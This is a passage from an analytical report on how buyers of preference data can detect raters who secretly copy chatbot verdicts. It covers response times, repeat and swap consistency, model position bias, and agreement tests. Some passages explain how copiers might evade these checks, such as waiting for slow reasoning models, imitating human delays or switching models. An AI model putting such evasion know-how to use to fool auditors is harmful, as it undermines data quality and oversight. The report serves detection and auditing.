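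Reasoning models create a further difficulty, because they also take longer on close pairs. In Davidson's experiment, people took 31% longer when both posts contained the same slur, or neither contained one, than when the posts differed in this respect. Six reasoning models wrote between 51% and 306% more reasoning on those pairs. Suppose that copying and clicking take 20 seconds and that the model reasons for 10 seconds on a clear pair:

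| Rater | Clear pair | Close pair | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest person in Davidson's experiment | – | – | 31% |
| Copier whose model reasons 51% longer | 30 s | 35 s | 17% |
| Copier whose model reasons 306% longer | 30 s | 61 s | 102% |

A rater who waits for a slow reasoning model and copies its answer could therefore pass the difficulty test more convincingly than an honest rater. The largest increase came from a small open-weight model, Qwen 3.5 9B, and the smallest from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which raters are more likely to use. The test should work better against raters who use a chatbot's fast mode.

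### How much preference strength real times reveal

The difficulty test can work only if the time honest raters take depends noticeably on how close the responses are. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) provides the most relevant evidence, though its aim was to teach reward models how strong each preference was without asking raters. The method ranks a rater's choices from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give wider score gaps to the faster ones.

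In simulations where the researchers generated choices and response times from the drift-diffusion model, using the times raised accuracy from 76.3% to 77.7%. With a less noisy simulation of response times, accuracy rose from 76.9% to 80.8%.

The researchers then tried real times from MultiPref, the dataset to which Zhang and colleagues added simulated cheaters. They tested the reward models on RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench:

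| What the reward model used as a sign of preference strength | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary training) | 52.6 |
| Random numbers | 47.7 |
| Real response times | 47.2 |
| Raters' stated strength | 53.2 |
| Agreement among the four raters | 55.6 |

Real times were no better than random numbers. On held-out MultiPref pairs the two were also nearly equal, at 72.4% and 72.2%.

The correlations in the data help explain why. For the typical rater, response time had a correlation of 0.47 with text length but only −0.08 with agreement among raters. Raters were quicker on clearer pairs, which fits the theory, but the link is tiny. It shrank to −0.05 when Kaufmann and colleagues compared only pairs of similar length. Longer pairs were slightly more divisive, so some of the apparent effect of difficulty was due to length. A copier whose times follow text length would show some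 of the same false effect.

Response times may be more useful for detecting model use than MultiPref suggests, because the recorded time covered the whole form, on which raters also scored helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and justified their choices. A buyer who wants to use response times should separately record when the rater makes the first choice.

Davidson did record the first click, on much shorter texts, and found a stronger but still weak link between response time and difficulty. The length of a model's reasoning about a pair is a rough measure of how close the choice is, and it correlated at only 0.15–0.19 with the time of a single decision on that pair. When Davidson averaged over all pairs with the same combination of slurs, the correlation rose to 0.85–0.93. Response times clearly reflect difficulty when averaged over many people, but an auditor has to judge one person's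 times.

These correlations give a rough idea of how many labels the difficulty test would need. Suppose the auditor wants to flag only 1% of honest raters and catch 80% of copiers, and that copiers' times have no link with closeness at all:

| Correlation between time and closeness for honest raters | Labels needed per rater |
|---|---|
| 0.19 (Davidson, upper figure) | about 270 |
| 0.15 (Davidson, lower figure) | about 440 |
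| 0.08 (MultiPref) | about 1,560 |

MultiPref's raters averaged only about 180 labels each. The calculation also assumes that every honest rater shows the same correlation, which is surely too optimistic.

Echenique and colleagues reached a more encouraging result for datasets that pool choices from anonymous raters with different tastes. If 60 people slightly prefer response A and 40 strongly prefer B, a count of choices favours A even though the average preference favours B. The 40 should decide faster, so response times can help to recover the average. They proved that their estimate approaches the true average as the data grows, even if each person makes only one choice, provided the drift-diffusion model holds and everyone is equally cautious.

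The test used 13,793 choices in which 98 people picked either a smaller sum of money today or a larger one later. The target was the average of the preferences estimated separately for each person. Cosine similarity to the target, which is 1 when two sets of preferences point in the same direction, was about 0.998 with response times and 0.993–0.994 without them. Adding response times therefore reduced the angular error from roughly 6.5 degrees to 3.6.

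So real response times can indicate preference strength, at least when the options are two sums of money and a delay that anyone can read in a second or two. The improvement came from pooling up to 5,000 choices at a time, which doesn't imply that one rater's times on a few hundred pairs of long responses would be enough to judge that rater.

### People who see a model's suggestions may not work faster

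Speed thresholds depend on the assumption that model use saves time. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara tested this assumption on crowd workers. They had preregistered the prediction that suggestions from a language model would make people faster.

Participants read extracts averaging 592 characters from community conversations in New York and Boston, and chose which themes from a fixed list applied. Some participants saw no suggestions. Others saw a model's suggested labels, either as a line of text, with or without a note that they came from AI, or already highlighted in the form. Five people labelled each extract in each condition.

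| Conversations | Suggestions | Average seconds per extract |
|---|---|---|
| New York | None | 54.3 |
| New York | GPT-4, as text | 78.0 |
| New York | GPT-4, as text marked as AI | 78.8 |
| New York | GPT-4, already highlighted | 66.2 |
| New York | Llama 3.1, as text | 91.1 |
| Boston | None | 72.2 |
| Boston | GPT-4, as text | 84.4 |

Every group with suggestions was slower on average, although the suggestions were predicted to save time. The delay may have come from a short question those groups also had to answer about how helpful the suggestions were, rather than from the suggestions themselves.

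The labels, meanwhile, moved a long way towards the model's. On the New York extracts, 40% of GPT-4's suggested labels were chosen by a majority of annotators who hadn't seen the suggestions. Among annotators who had seen them, this rose to 81–87%, depending on how the suggestions appeared. The share chosen by all five annotators rose from 8% to 28–38%. The number of extracts labelled with one theme, basing vaccine decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19 when annotators saw the suggestions as text. Attention checks didn't reveal the change either. Annotators failed 11.6% of them overall, with no significant difference between conditions.

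A minimum-time threshold would therefore probably miss raters who ask for a model's opinion before deciding, even if that opinion changes many of their labels. Raising the threshold would mostly catch honest raters who work fast. This fits the survey by Xu and Malkin, in which suspected model users were, if anything, slower than everyone else. A low threshold is still useful for finding people who didn't read the responses, whether or not they used a model.

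The experiment is an imperfect model of covert use. Participants saw the suggestions on the page without any effort, while a rater who secretly consults a chatbot has to copy the text and wait, which should add time. But such a rater is often trying to finish sooner and may skip the reading. Schroeder and colleagues note that people might accept suggestions more quickly under a different pay scheme. Participants also chose themes from a list, which is a different task from comparing two responses.

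### Innocent reasons for unusual times

A specialist may spot a fatal error in the first line of a response and reasonably stop reading, while a general reader may need several minutes for the same pair. Response times also depend on how cautious the rater is. In the drift-diffusion model, doubling the caution parameter c makes decisions on an evenly matched pair take four times as long. An auditor should therefore compare each rater's times mainly with that rater's own times on other pairs.

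Breaks can badly distort a rater's mean response time. If a rater takes a minute on each of 99 pairs and leaves the hundredth open for half an hour, the mean rises from 60 seconds to about 77, while the median doesn't change. Raters may also pause to check a fact. Those pauses depend on whether a response contains something worth checking and may have little to do with how closely matched the two responses are.

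Raters don't always take longer on longer texts. Kaufmann and colleagues found that grouping pairs by length made little difference to their results, and they suggest that some raters skim or skip parts of longer responses. MultiPref also had only 5,323 different prompts for its 10,461 pairs, so a rater who saw the same prompt twice had less to read the second time. Raters get faster with practice over a session, fatigue and boredom can make them faster or slower, and those paid per task have an incentive to work quickly.

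Delays can also be imitated, although Link and colleagues still caught 90% of cases after telling their agent to copy human patterns.

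## Testing consistency on repeated and reordered pairs

A rater who copies a chatbot's choices can delay each click to look human, but has less control over whether the choices are consistent with each other. An auditor can show some pairs twice, or in related groups, and count how often the rater's labels contradict each other. The results are hard to interpret because honest raters and models both contradict themselves fairly often.

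### Three checks and how to plant them

The simplest check is to show the rater the same pair again later, with both responses on the same sides. Repeat consistency is the share of these pairs on which the rater makes the same choice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, chosen at random. At least 20 other items should come in between, and the repeat should preferably be in a different session, so that the rater doesn't just remember the first answer. In their example, repeating 5% of items adds $250 to a $5,000 project. A gap of a few days is probably better than one of months, during which the rater's standards may change.

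A swap check also repeats a pair, but with the sides reversed. A rater who judges the text should choose the same response again, which means clicking on the other side. Someone who always clicks on the first response scores perfectly on plain repeats and zero on swapped ones, so an auditor who uses only plain repeats will mistake that person for a very reliable rater.

A circularity check needs three responses to the same prompt. The rater compares A with B, B with C, and C with A, doing other work in between. The three choices have eight possible outcomes, two of which are circular (A over B, B over C, and C over A, or the reverse). A rater who clicks at random therefore produces a circle in 25% of triples. Many projects collect only two responses per prompt, so the buyer would have to generate a third.

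Honest raters sometimes fail all three checks, mostly when the responses are close. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the expected rates for a rater who judges afresh each time and doesn't favour either side. With a score gap of 1, this rater picks the better response 73% of the time, so they make the same choice twice with probability 0.73² + 0.27² ≈ 0.61. The responses in each of the table's triples have evenly spaced scores.

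| Score gap between neighbouring responses | Same choice on a repeat or swap | Circular triples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 61% | 13% |
| 2 | 79% | 3% |
| 4 | 96% | under 0.1% |

A rater who receives pairs in which one response is clearly better will look far more consistent than one who receives close pairs. The auditor should therefore give every rater the same test pairs, or at least compare each rater with verified raters on pairs of similar difficulty.

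### How consistent honest people are

The most relevant human figure comes from the three-day repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Ten people, who couldn't see their earlier choices, preferred the same response on 51 of 75 pairs (68.0%). As expected, they were more consistent when their preference was strong (73.9% of 46 pairs) than when it was slight (58.6% of 29 pairs), but with so few pairs the difference could be due to chance.

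We would expect a rate of 68% from raters who, each time they see a pair, have an 80% chance of picking the same response, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A forced choice would probably have produced a somewhat higher rate, because the scale included "about the same" and a move to that option counted as a change. With so small a sample, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 79%, and the range is wider if some of the ten people were much more consistent than others.

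People can also disagree with themselves within a single session. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, had 530 people talk to four chatbots at once, then rank them and separately score each one. The ranking and the scores agreed on the best chatbot in 68.8% of trials, compared with 25% by chance. The two questions had different formats and there were four options, so this isn't a repeat test, and the figure's closeness to 68.0% is a coincidence.

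Careful people can be much more consistent. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports a test in which people rated pairs of responses on a five-point scale, then rated some again after a substantial delay with the order reversed. No rating moved by more than one point. Although the test used ratings rather than choices, the result makes it hard to treat high consistency as a sign of model use.

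There seems to be no good figure for how often one person makes circular choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The closest comes from *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), in which 20 graduate students compared answers from sets of six, with every pair appearing in both orders. The two verdicts conflicted on 14.5% of pairs when the answers came from models of very different ability, and on 33.2% when all six came from the same model. But the researchers deliberately gave the two orders to different students, so these figures measure disagreement between people.

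Feng and colleagues also counted the minimum number of verdicts, out of 30 per question, that would have to change to produce a coherent ranking. This averaged 2.2 for the easier sets and 6.5 for the harder ones. Each pair with conflicting verdicts needs at least one change, and these pairs account for 2.2 changes on the easier sets and 5.0 on the harder ones. Circular choices therefore added almost nothing on the easier sets. The remaining 1.5 changes on the harder sets could easily come from combining the verdicts of several students whose individual preferences were coherent.

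### Inconsistent raters and harm labels

Rater consistency can affect the final data. Ghafouri and colleagues studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. When they filtered out the more inconsistent raters, the majority harm label flipped on 18.6% of prompts.

This inconsistency measure doesn't use repeated items. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy, and the researchers kept only the themes on which all three agreed. For each rater and each theme with at least five rated prompts, they then calculated

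inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of that rater's scores

The random sets contain as many prompts as the theme does. A ratio well below 1 means that the rater scores prompts on the same theme alike. A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores are no more alike within the theme than within a random set.

Raters who were more consistent than the median gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the others. Because the inconsistent raters were also more permissive, Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency doesn't cancel out over many labels as random noise would. They argue that buyers should check whether raters have stable preferences before deciding how to combine those preferences. They leave open whether filtering produces a better reward model.

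The ratio is an imperfect measure of reliability because a careful rater who scores a mild prompt about self-harm low and a severe one high will have a higher ratio than someone who reacts only to the topic. In a simulation that drew five raters per prompt, the majority label changed on 17 prompts when all five came from the more consistent half and on 11 when they came from the less consistent half, but these changes don't establish which group was right.

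The researchers found real repeats in another dataset, PRISM, where one person had scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100. But they selected their 44 cases because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often people score repeats consistently.

Ghafouri and colleagues treat stability over time as a mark of a genuine preference and suggest excluding or closely reviewing raters who lack it. A rater who copies answers from a stable model would pass that test more easily than most honest raters, so a buyer who filtered on consistency alone could end up with a larger share of model-made labels than before.

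### Repeatability and position bias of model judges

Model judges shown the same pair again in the same order usually repeat their choice more often than the 68% found for people. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a model picked the same winner in 98.6% of 493 repeated requests. The six models that Casu and colleagues tested repeated their verdicts 81–97% of the time.

Models are less stable on close pairs. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, ran two older OpenAI models 50 times on each of 29 deliberately close pairs. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the model's majority verdict for that pair, which implies that two runs would agree roughly 80% of the time. Response order varied at random between runs, so position caused some of these differences.

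Swapping the sides of a pair changes many more verdicts than repeating it unchanged. The largest recent comparisons include *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which tested 12 judges in several languages, and *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), which had four models choose between summaries. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) tested six models on school texts and student essays.

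| Source | Model judge | Same choice after a swap |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% (varied answers), 75% (similar answers) |
| Feng and colleagues | GPT-5-Chat | 86% (varied answers), 56% (similar answers) |
| *JEV versus LLMs* | One model, two studies | 91% |
| Brocai and Becker | GPT-5.4-mini | 80% (school texts), 73% (essays) |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | GPT-5.2 | 78% |
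| Ai and colleagues | Eight frontier models | 69% on average |
| *PRIMEAPE* | Twelve models | 65% on average |
| *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* | Four models | 47–76% |

The GPT-5.2 row allows the fairest comparison with people because its pairs came from the same project as the human repeat test. GPT-5.2 kept its choice on 77.7% of 291 pairs where people had stated a strong preference, while people kept their own strong preferences in 73.9% of 46 repeats. With so few human repeats, the gap is far too small to distinguish a model from a person.

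Brocai and Becker explain that the figures vary so much because judges mostly change their verdicts on pairs that are close in quality, where the Bradley-Terry formula predicts frequent changes anyway. On the school texts, GPT-5.4-mini kept its choice on 66% of the quarter of pairs closest in quality and 96% of the quarter furthest apart. None of the six models produced a strictly circular triple, but the researchers counted any verdict that changed with the order of the texts as a tie. A rater who copies only one verdict per pair could therefore still submit some circular triples.

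The position of a response seems to affect people's choices much less than models' choices. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues placed the four chatbots in random positions, so each position would win about 25% of the time if position had no effect. People chose the chatbot in the last position 28.6% of the time and those in each of the other positions 23–24% of the time. GPT-4o, ranking the same conversations while role-playing each participant, ranked the first chatbot highest 33.8% of the time and the last 15.0%.

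### What high and low consistency can mean

A rater with high repeat consistency may be copying one model, or may have clear standards and concentrate well. Low consistency has even more possible explanations, as a rough calculation shows. Assume that a model repeats its choice on 90% of pairs, an honest rater does so on 68%, the model and the rater agree on 70%, and two different models agree on 77%. The last figure is realistic. *AgentLens* (2026) reports that two frontier models picked different winners in 23% of comparisons between coding agents, and Yagubyan's two models agreed on 76% of pairs.

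| Rater | Expected repeat consistency |
|---|---|
| Clicks at random | 50% |
| Ordinary honest rater | 68% |
| Copies a model or judges honestly, at random each time | about 75% |
| Copies one of two models, at random each time | about 84% |
| Copies one model throughout | 90% |
| Very careful honest rater | perhaps 90% |

Raters who click at random, as one contractor told 404 Media he or she did, have the lowest consistency scores, and the other groups' scores overlap. A rater who switches between models looks less like a machine than one who uses a single model. A rater who uses a model for only some pairs looks even more like an ordinary honest rater, because a repeated pair often compares the model's choice with the rater's own. If the responses in each pair were closer in quality, every score except the random clicker's would fall, so a rater who always copies a model but gets difficult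 pairs could easily score lower than an honest rater who gets clear ones.

An auditor can use repeated pairs to rule out random clicking before checking how well the labels agree with those of model judges. Low consistency suggests random clicking more than honest work. High consistency suggests that the labeler paid attention to the task, but it is weaker evidence of model use because either a person or a model could have done so.

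### How many repeats an auditor needs

Even if consistency had only one explanation, measuring it for one rater takes many labels. The standard error of an observed rate is the square root of p × (1 − p) / n, where p is the true rate and n is the number of repeats. With 50 repeats and a true rate of 68%,

√(0.68 × 0.32 / 50) ≈ 0.066

or 6.6 percentage points. About 95% of such raters would have an observed rate between 55% and 81%, so an observed 80% is quite compatible with a true 68%.

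Suppose the auditor flags anyone who makes the same choice on at least 42 of 50 repeats. This would flag about 1% of honest raters whose true consistency rate is 68%, but only 31% of raters whose true rate is 80%. Catching 80% of the second group at the same false positive rate would take about 140 repeats. If repeats made up 5–8% of the work, a rater would need to label between 1,750 and 2,800 items to reach that number.

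Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that 15–20 repeats per rater are enough for a reliable estimate. With 20 repeats, the standard error is about 10 percentage points at a true consistency rate of 68%, which is precise enough to identify a rater with very unstable choices but little else. An auditor using about 22 repeats could flag 80% of raters whose true rate is 95%, but the test would flag honest raters with the same rate just as often. More repeats would make the estimate more precise but would not show why a rater's consistency is high.

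Checking for circular triples doesn't reduce the number of labels needed. If honest raters produce circles in 13% of triples and random clickers in 25%, it takes about 86 triples, or roughly 260 labels, to catch 80% of the clickers while flagging 1% of honest raters.

### Testing for a model's side preference

Swapped pairs are more informative if the auditor first finds pairs on which a reference model picks the same position in both orders. In *PRIMEAPE*, judges picked the first response both times in 15.0% of comparisons and the second both times in 4.2%. On these pairs, a rater who pastes the responses into a model in screen order and copies its verdict will tend to pick the model's favoured position twice.

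An honest person is much less likely to click on the first side in both orders. If someone without a side preference chooses response A with probability p, the chance of this is p × (1 − p), which is never more than 25%, even if the person likes exactly what models like.

If the copied model picks its favoured side 90% of the time in each order, a copier does so in both orders on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of these pairs. Taking the honest rate as 25%, each pair multiplies the likelihood ratio by one of two numbers:

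- the favoured side both times: 0.81 / 0.25 ≈ 3.2
- any other result: 0.19 / 0.75 ≈ 0.25

The natural logarithm of the ratio grows by about 0.69 per pair on average, so showing ten pairs twice, which takes 20 labels, would typically bring the ratio to about 1,000. The auditor can choose these pairs without paying for verified human labels, which are needed to choose the disputed pairs in an agreement test.

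No published audit seems to have tried this test, and it depends heavily on knowing which model the rater used. *BayesJudge* (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second position when judging summaries, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash was almost neutral. A model's position preference can even reverse between tasks. In Brocai and Becker's tests, when swapping the texts changed GPT-5.4-mini's verdict, the model had picked the first text 97% of the time for school texts and 3% of the time for essays. Some newer models may show little order bias to detect. In *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026), order had almost no effect on GPT-5.6-Terra when it chose between attributes for an AI, whereas Claude Sonnet 5 changed its choice on almost half of the pairs on which it had a definite preference.

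A person who habitually clicks on the first response would also appear to be copying the reference model if it favoured that side. The auditor can identify such people by adding clear pairs on which the model picks the same response in both orders, since they will get half of them wrong. Verified raters should label the planted pairs too, because the 25% limit applies only to people with no side preference.

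## Telling a model-assisted rater from a human with similar tastes

Some honest raters make much the same choices as a model judge would. An auditor who relies on agreement with the model will suspect these raters first. Whether more labels can clear them depends on how closely their choices match the model's.

### When no number of labels is enough

Let p be the probability that an honest rater picks the first response in a particular pair, and q the probability that a model-assisted rater submits it. The label "first" has a likelihood ratio of q / p, and the label "second" has a ratio of (1 − q) / (1 − p). If p equals q, both ratios are 1. If p equals q on every pair, and each label depends only on the pair, the ratio for a whole set of labels is

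1 × 1 × 1 × … = 1

The model-assisted rater and the human with similar tastes produce every possible set of labels with the same probability. Even after a thousand labels, an auditor's best estimate of the chance that a rater used a model is still the base rate of model use among raters, and a better algorithm can't improve it. Only evidence from outside the labels can separate the two, such as response times, written reasons or someone watching the rater work.

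This condition is strict, because equal overall agreement rates aren't enough to meet it. Suppose that an honest rater and a copier both agree with the auditor's judge on 90% of pairs, but the honest rater's disagreements are nearly all about data reports with too few figures. The auditor could soon tell the two apart by giving them a batch of data reports. The condition also takes into account the order in which the responses are shown, so a person with no preference for either side can't fully match a model that has one.

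Near-matches are a more realistic problem. Suppose again that a copier agrees with the auditor's judge on 90% of pairs:

| Honest rater's own agreement with the judge | Labels needed for a likelihood ratio of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 70% | about 60 |
| 80% | about 190 |
| 85% | about 630 |
| 88% | about 3,500 |
| 90%, with equal probabilities on every pair | no number is enough |

These figures assume that the auditor knows how often this rater would agree with the judge when working honestly. If the auditor assumes the pool's average of 70% instead, an honest rater who agrees 88% of the time will typically look like a copier after about 77 labels, far fewer than the auditor needs to decide the case properly.

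### Why people and models choose alike

Developers train chatbots on human preferences, so we should expect a model to share many of them. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play the part of each of their participants, and found that the model and the participants favoured longer, more specific and more sycophantic conversations (more flattery, less disagreement) to about the same degree. The only difference in taste was that people gave more credit to chatbots that tried to form a relationship with them.

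People also often like machine-written prose. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026), readers preferred a model's story to a human one in 67% of ratings. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports that people who could edit an AI-written paragraph until it reflected their opinion made fewer and smaller edits than the researchers expected.

Raters and models agree even more when they follow the same instructions. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people each checked 30 chatbot responses against written rules. A model judge that applied the same rules agreed with them 86.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71, within 0.05 of the kappa between people. Clearer guidelines therefore give a buyer better labels but leave honest raters less room to differ from a model.

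A third possible cause, for which there is little evidence, is that people who use AI every day come to like its style. Kirk and colleagues followed up with 530 people two years after a first study. The share who used language models daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%, but 92.0% agreed that the preferences they had written down in 2023 still held, and the only theme that had become significantly more common was a wish for personalised guidance. These preferences described how a chatbot should behave, so people's taste in actual responses may still have changed without their noticing.

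*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that, after a month of daily AI use, the share of participants who would choose an AI to talk to about personal matters rose from 31.6% to 43.2% among those assigned personal topics and from 24.9% to 34.4% among those with open-ended topics. It hardly changed among those assigned non-personal topics. These figures measure whom people prefer to talk to, rather than which responses they prefer. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) found only small differences between frequent and infrequent AI users in which emails they wanted help with. Nobody appears to have tested whether heavy users choose between responses more as a model would.

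### Fourteen text-coding tasks

The most thorough comparison of people and models under identical instructions comes from political science. Nakamura and colleagues took one yes-or-no question, such as whether a campaign message attacks the opponent, from each of 14 published studies and drew 100 texts for each question. Thirteen models, released between May 2024 and April 2026, answered every question, as did the three researchers, all doctoral students in the field. The researchers hadn't practiced the tasks and didn't discuss difficult cases, so a trained team would probably have agreed more often.

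The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha. Like kappa, it is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, but it can handle more than two raters. They divided the studies into two groups according to how well the three people agreed:

| | Seven more reliable tasks | Seven less reliable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha among the three people | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Alpha between a model and the people (all models except Mistral 7B) | 0.47–0.64 | 0.29–0.44 |
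| Model matches one person when the other two agree | 89% | 81% |
| Model matches one person when the other two disagree | 66% | 65% |

Apart from the oldest model, Mistral 7B, the models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. The models also disagreed with each other more often on texts that divided people. On the more reliable tasks, two models picked at random gave different answers 7.5% of the time when the three people were unanimous and 25% when they were split.

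Much of the disagreement came from vague instructions. For one task, the researchers wrote a clearer codebook (the rules for classifying texts), and agreement among the three people, measured by alpha, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Several models then reached an alpha of 0.54–0.64 with the people, although two small models did worse under the longer rules.

The 165 crowd workers each classified 20 texts, and the models had disagreed on half of these. The survey page disabled copying and pasting to discourage model use. Crowd workers had an average alpha of 0.20 with the three researchers, compared with 0.33 for the models on the same texts, and the models were closer to the researchers in 11 of the 14 studies.

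For two of the studies, five specialists with doctorates also classified 20 texts per study. This allows a rough calculation of what an auditor would see:

| Who agrees with a model | Texts on which models mostly agreed | Texts on which models were most divided |
|---|---|---|
| Another model | 98.6% | 57.1% |
| One of the three researchers | 95.9% | 58.2% |
| A specialist | 89.5% | 56.4% |
| A crowd worker | 68.3% | 56.6% |

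The first row approximates a rater who copies a different model from the auditor's. On the texts where models mostly agreed, an auditor would need about 22 labels to reach a likelihood ratio of 1,000 in favor of such a rater over a typical crowd worker, and about 560 to reach it over one of the three researchers. On the texts where models were divided, the researchers agreed with models slightly more often than models agreed with each other. The samples are small, and choosing texts by how well the models agreed partly determines the first row. But an auditor using an agreement test can clearly mistake attentiveness for model use, because a crowd worker who started to read carefully would look much more like a model.

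### How far this carries to preferences

Nakamura and colleagues' coders had a written definition to apply, whereas a preference rater often has to decide whether, for example, warmth matters more than brevity. Honest raters therefore have more room to disagree. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) reanalysed MultiPref and found that the two experts who judged each pair disagreed 50.1% of the time.

Jha also found no sign that disagreement was concentrated on hard cases. The experts' majority verdict differed from that of the two ordinary crowd workers on 48% of pairs when the two chatbots were closely matched in quality and on 51% when they were far apart. The gap in chatbot quality is a crude measure of difficulty, because a good chatbot sometimes gives a bad answer, but the result doesn't resemble the pattern in the political texts.

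If preferences vary more, a model could still be as close to most people as they are to each other. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) tests this by drawing three human labels for each item, replacing one with a model's label and measuring how alpha changes. This is repeated on many random samples of items, and the model passes if disagreement almost certainly rises by no more than 10%. Because the model replaces one person, it doesn't benefit from being compared with a smoothed human average, the problem described in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026).

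On MultiPref, alpha among three human raters was 0.28. It rose to 0.33 when Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced one of them and fell to 0.24 when GPT-5.6 Terra did. Two of the three rater pairs in each mixed group include the model, so these figures imply an alpha of roughly 0.36 between Gemini and a person, and 0.22 between GPT and a person. Someone who copied Gemini's labels would therefore look like a person who agrees with other raters more than most people do.

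Whether a model passes depends heavily on the task. Across 20 datasets and 18 models, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 95 when each used its best prompt. None passed on a set of persuasion judgments. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025), which ran an earlier test of the same kind, found that a model could blend into a group of people rating films but couldn't show the same for ratings of political claims. This is the reverse of what we would expect if models were good at applying rules and bad at imitating taste. Blending in can be easy when people barely agree with each other. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, even a model that answered at random sometimes passed once agreement among the human raters (alpha) fell below 0.1.

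A model can pass such a test and still leave evidence in its labels, because the test compares overall levels of agreement, while the limit at which labels carry no evidence requires equal probabilities on every pair. For example, a model that fits into a group can still tend to undervalue figures in data reports, and an auditor could use that tendency to identify it.

Models are also much worse at predicting an individual's choices than a group's. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's background, stated preferences and conversations. Its rankings of the four chatbots matched the participants' overall order of preference, except that it swapped the top two. But it picked the individual's favourite only 40.1% of the time, whereas that person's own separate scores identified it 68.8% of the time and chance would give 25%. GPT-4o is an old model, and stronger ones are harder to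 tell from people, but *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) still reports correlations of only about 0.3 between human ratings of personalised responses and those of recent judges such as GPT-5.4.

The more a task depends on personal taste, the better the chance of telling a model-assisted rater from a human with similar tastes. Even on such tasks, though, a model's choices partly overlap with a person's. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), reward models given no information about the user still picked the response that suited that user 70–75% of the time, because many personal preferences, such as clear structure, are widely shared. In *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025), the range was 60–69%.

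### How much honest raters differ from each other

How much honest raters vary in their agreement with the judge matters more to an auditor than their average agreement. A rater who agreed with the judge on 88% of pairs would be very suspicious if every honest rater fell between 68% and 72%, but the same figure would be weak evidence if honest raters ranged from 55% to 90%.

There is little data on this spread. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), two graduate students and GPT-4.1 rated 100 responses on a five-point scale. One student's ratings matched the model's exactly on 80% of the responses and the other's on 62%, while the students matched each other on only 56%. Chance could explain part of the 18-point gap but hardly all of it. Assuming both students rated without a model's help, the first is the sort of rater an agreement test would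 wrongly flag, because they agreed with the model much more often than with the other student.

How closely a model agrees with human raters also depends on the kind of rater. Jha compared three open-weight model judges with the crowd workers and experts in MultiPref, and all three agreed more with the crowd workers' majority than with the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Jha suggests that this may be because developers train models on labels from paid crowd workers, but could not test this. Another possible explanation is that some of the crowd workers had used a model. Models don't always agree more with crowd workers, though. Narayanan's judge was much closer to experts, and the models in the political science study were closer to the doctoral students.

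Many preference datasets have too few labels per person to distinguish a model-assisted rater from a human with similar tastes. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, for example, 288 people judged only ten pairs each. With ten pairs, the estimate for a rater whose true agreement rate is 70% has a standard error of 14 percentage points, which would hide most real differences between people.

A buyer can measure the spread directly with verified raters. Suppose that 20 of them label 200 pairs each and agree with the judge on 70% on average, with a standard deviation of 8 points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3.2 points, so the real differences between people have a standard deviation of

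√(8² − 3.2²) ≈ 7.3 points

If honest raters' true agreement rates follow a bell curve, about 2% of them would be above 85%. In a well-run pool, that may be more people than use a model. The estimate is rough because it comes from only 20 verified raters, and it is least reliable at the extremes, where accuracy matters most.

### The rater's own baseline

An auditor can use a supervised session to check whether a rater's agreement with the model depends on being watched, which is easier than working out how much people's tastes differ. The rater labels a set of pairs in a supervised room or on a locked-down computer, and the auditor compares the rate of agreement with the rate on similar pairs from the rater's ordinary work. An honest rater with model-like tastes should have a high rate in both settings, so the session can clear someone whom a comparison with other raters would flag.

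An auditor needs about 80 labels in each setting to catch 80% of raters who copy on every pair while flagging 1% of honest ones, if the rater agrees with the judge on 70% of pairs when working alone and 90% when copying. The number rises to about 255 if the rate when working alone is 80%, and to about 880 if it is 85%. Using disputed pairs also reduces the number of labels needed. About a dozen in each setting would be enough for a rater who honestly sides with the model on 30% of them, and about 130 for one who does so on 75%.

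The auditor should compare agreement rates rather than ask whether the rater repeats earlier choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who repeated comparisons after three days chose the same side 68.0% of the time. Someone who had copied a model's choices would also repeat many of them when working unaided, because their own taste often agrees with the model's. If the two agree 70% of the time, the copier will look slightly more consistent than an honest rater.

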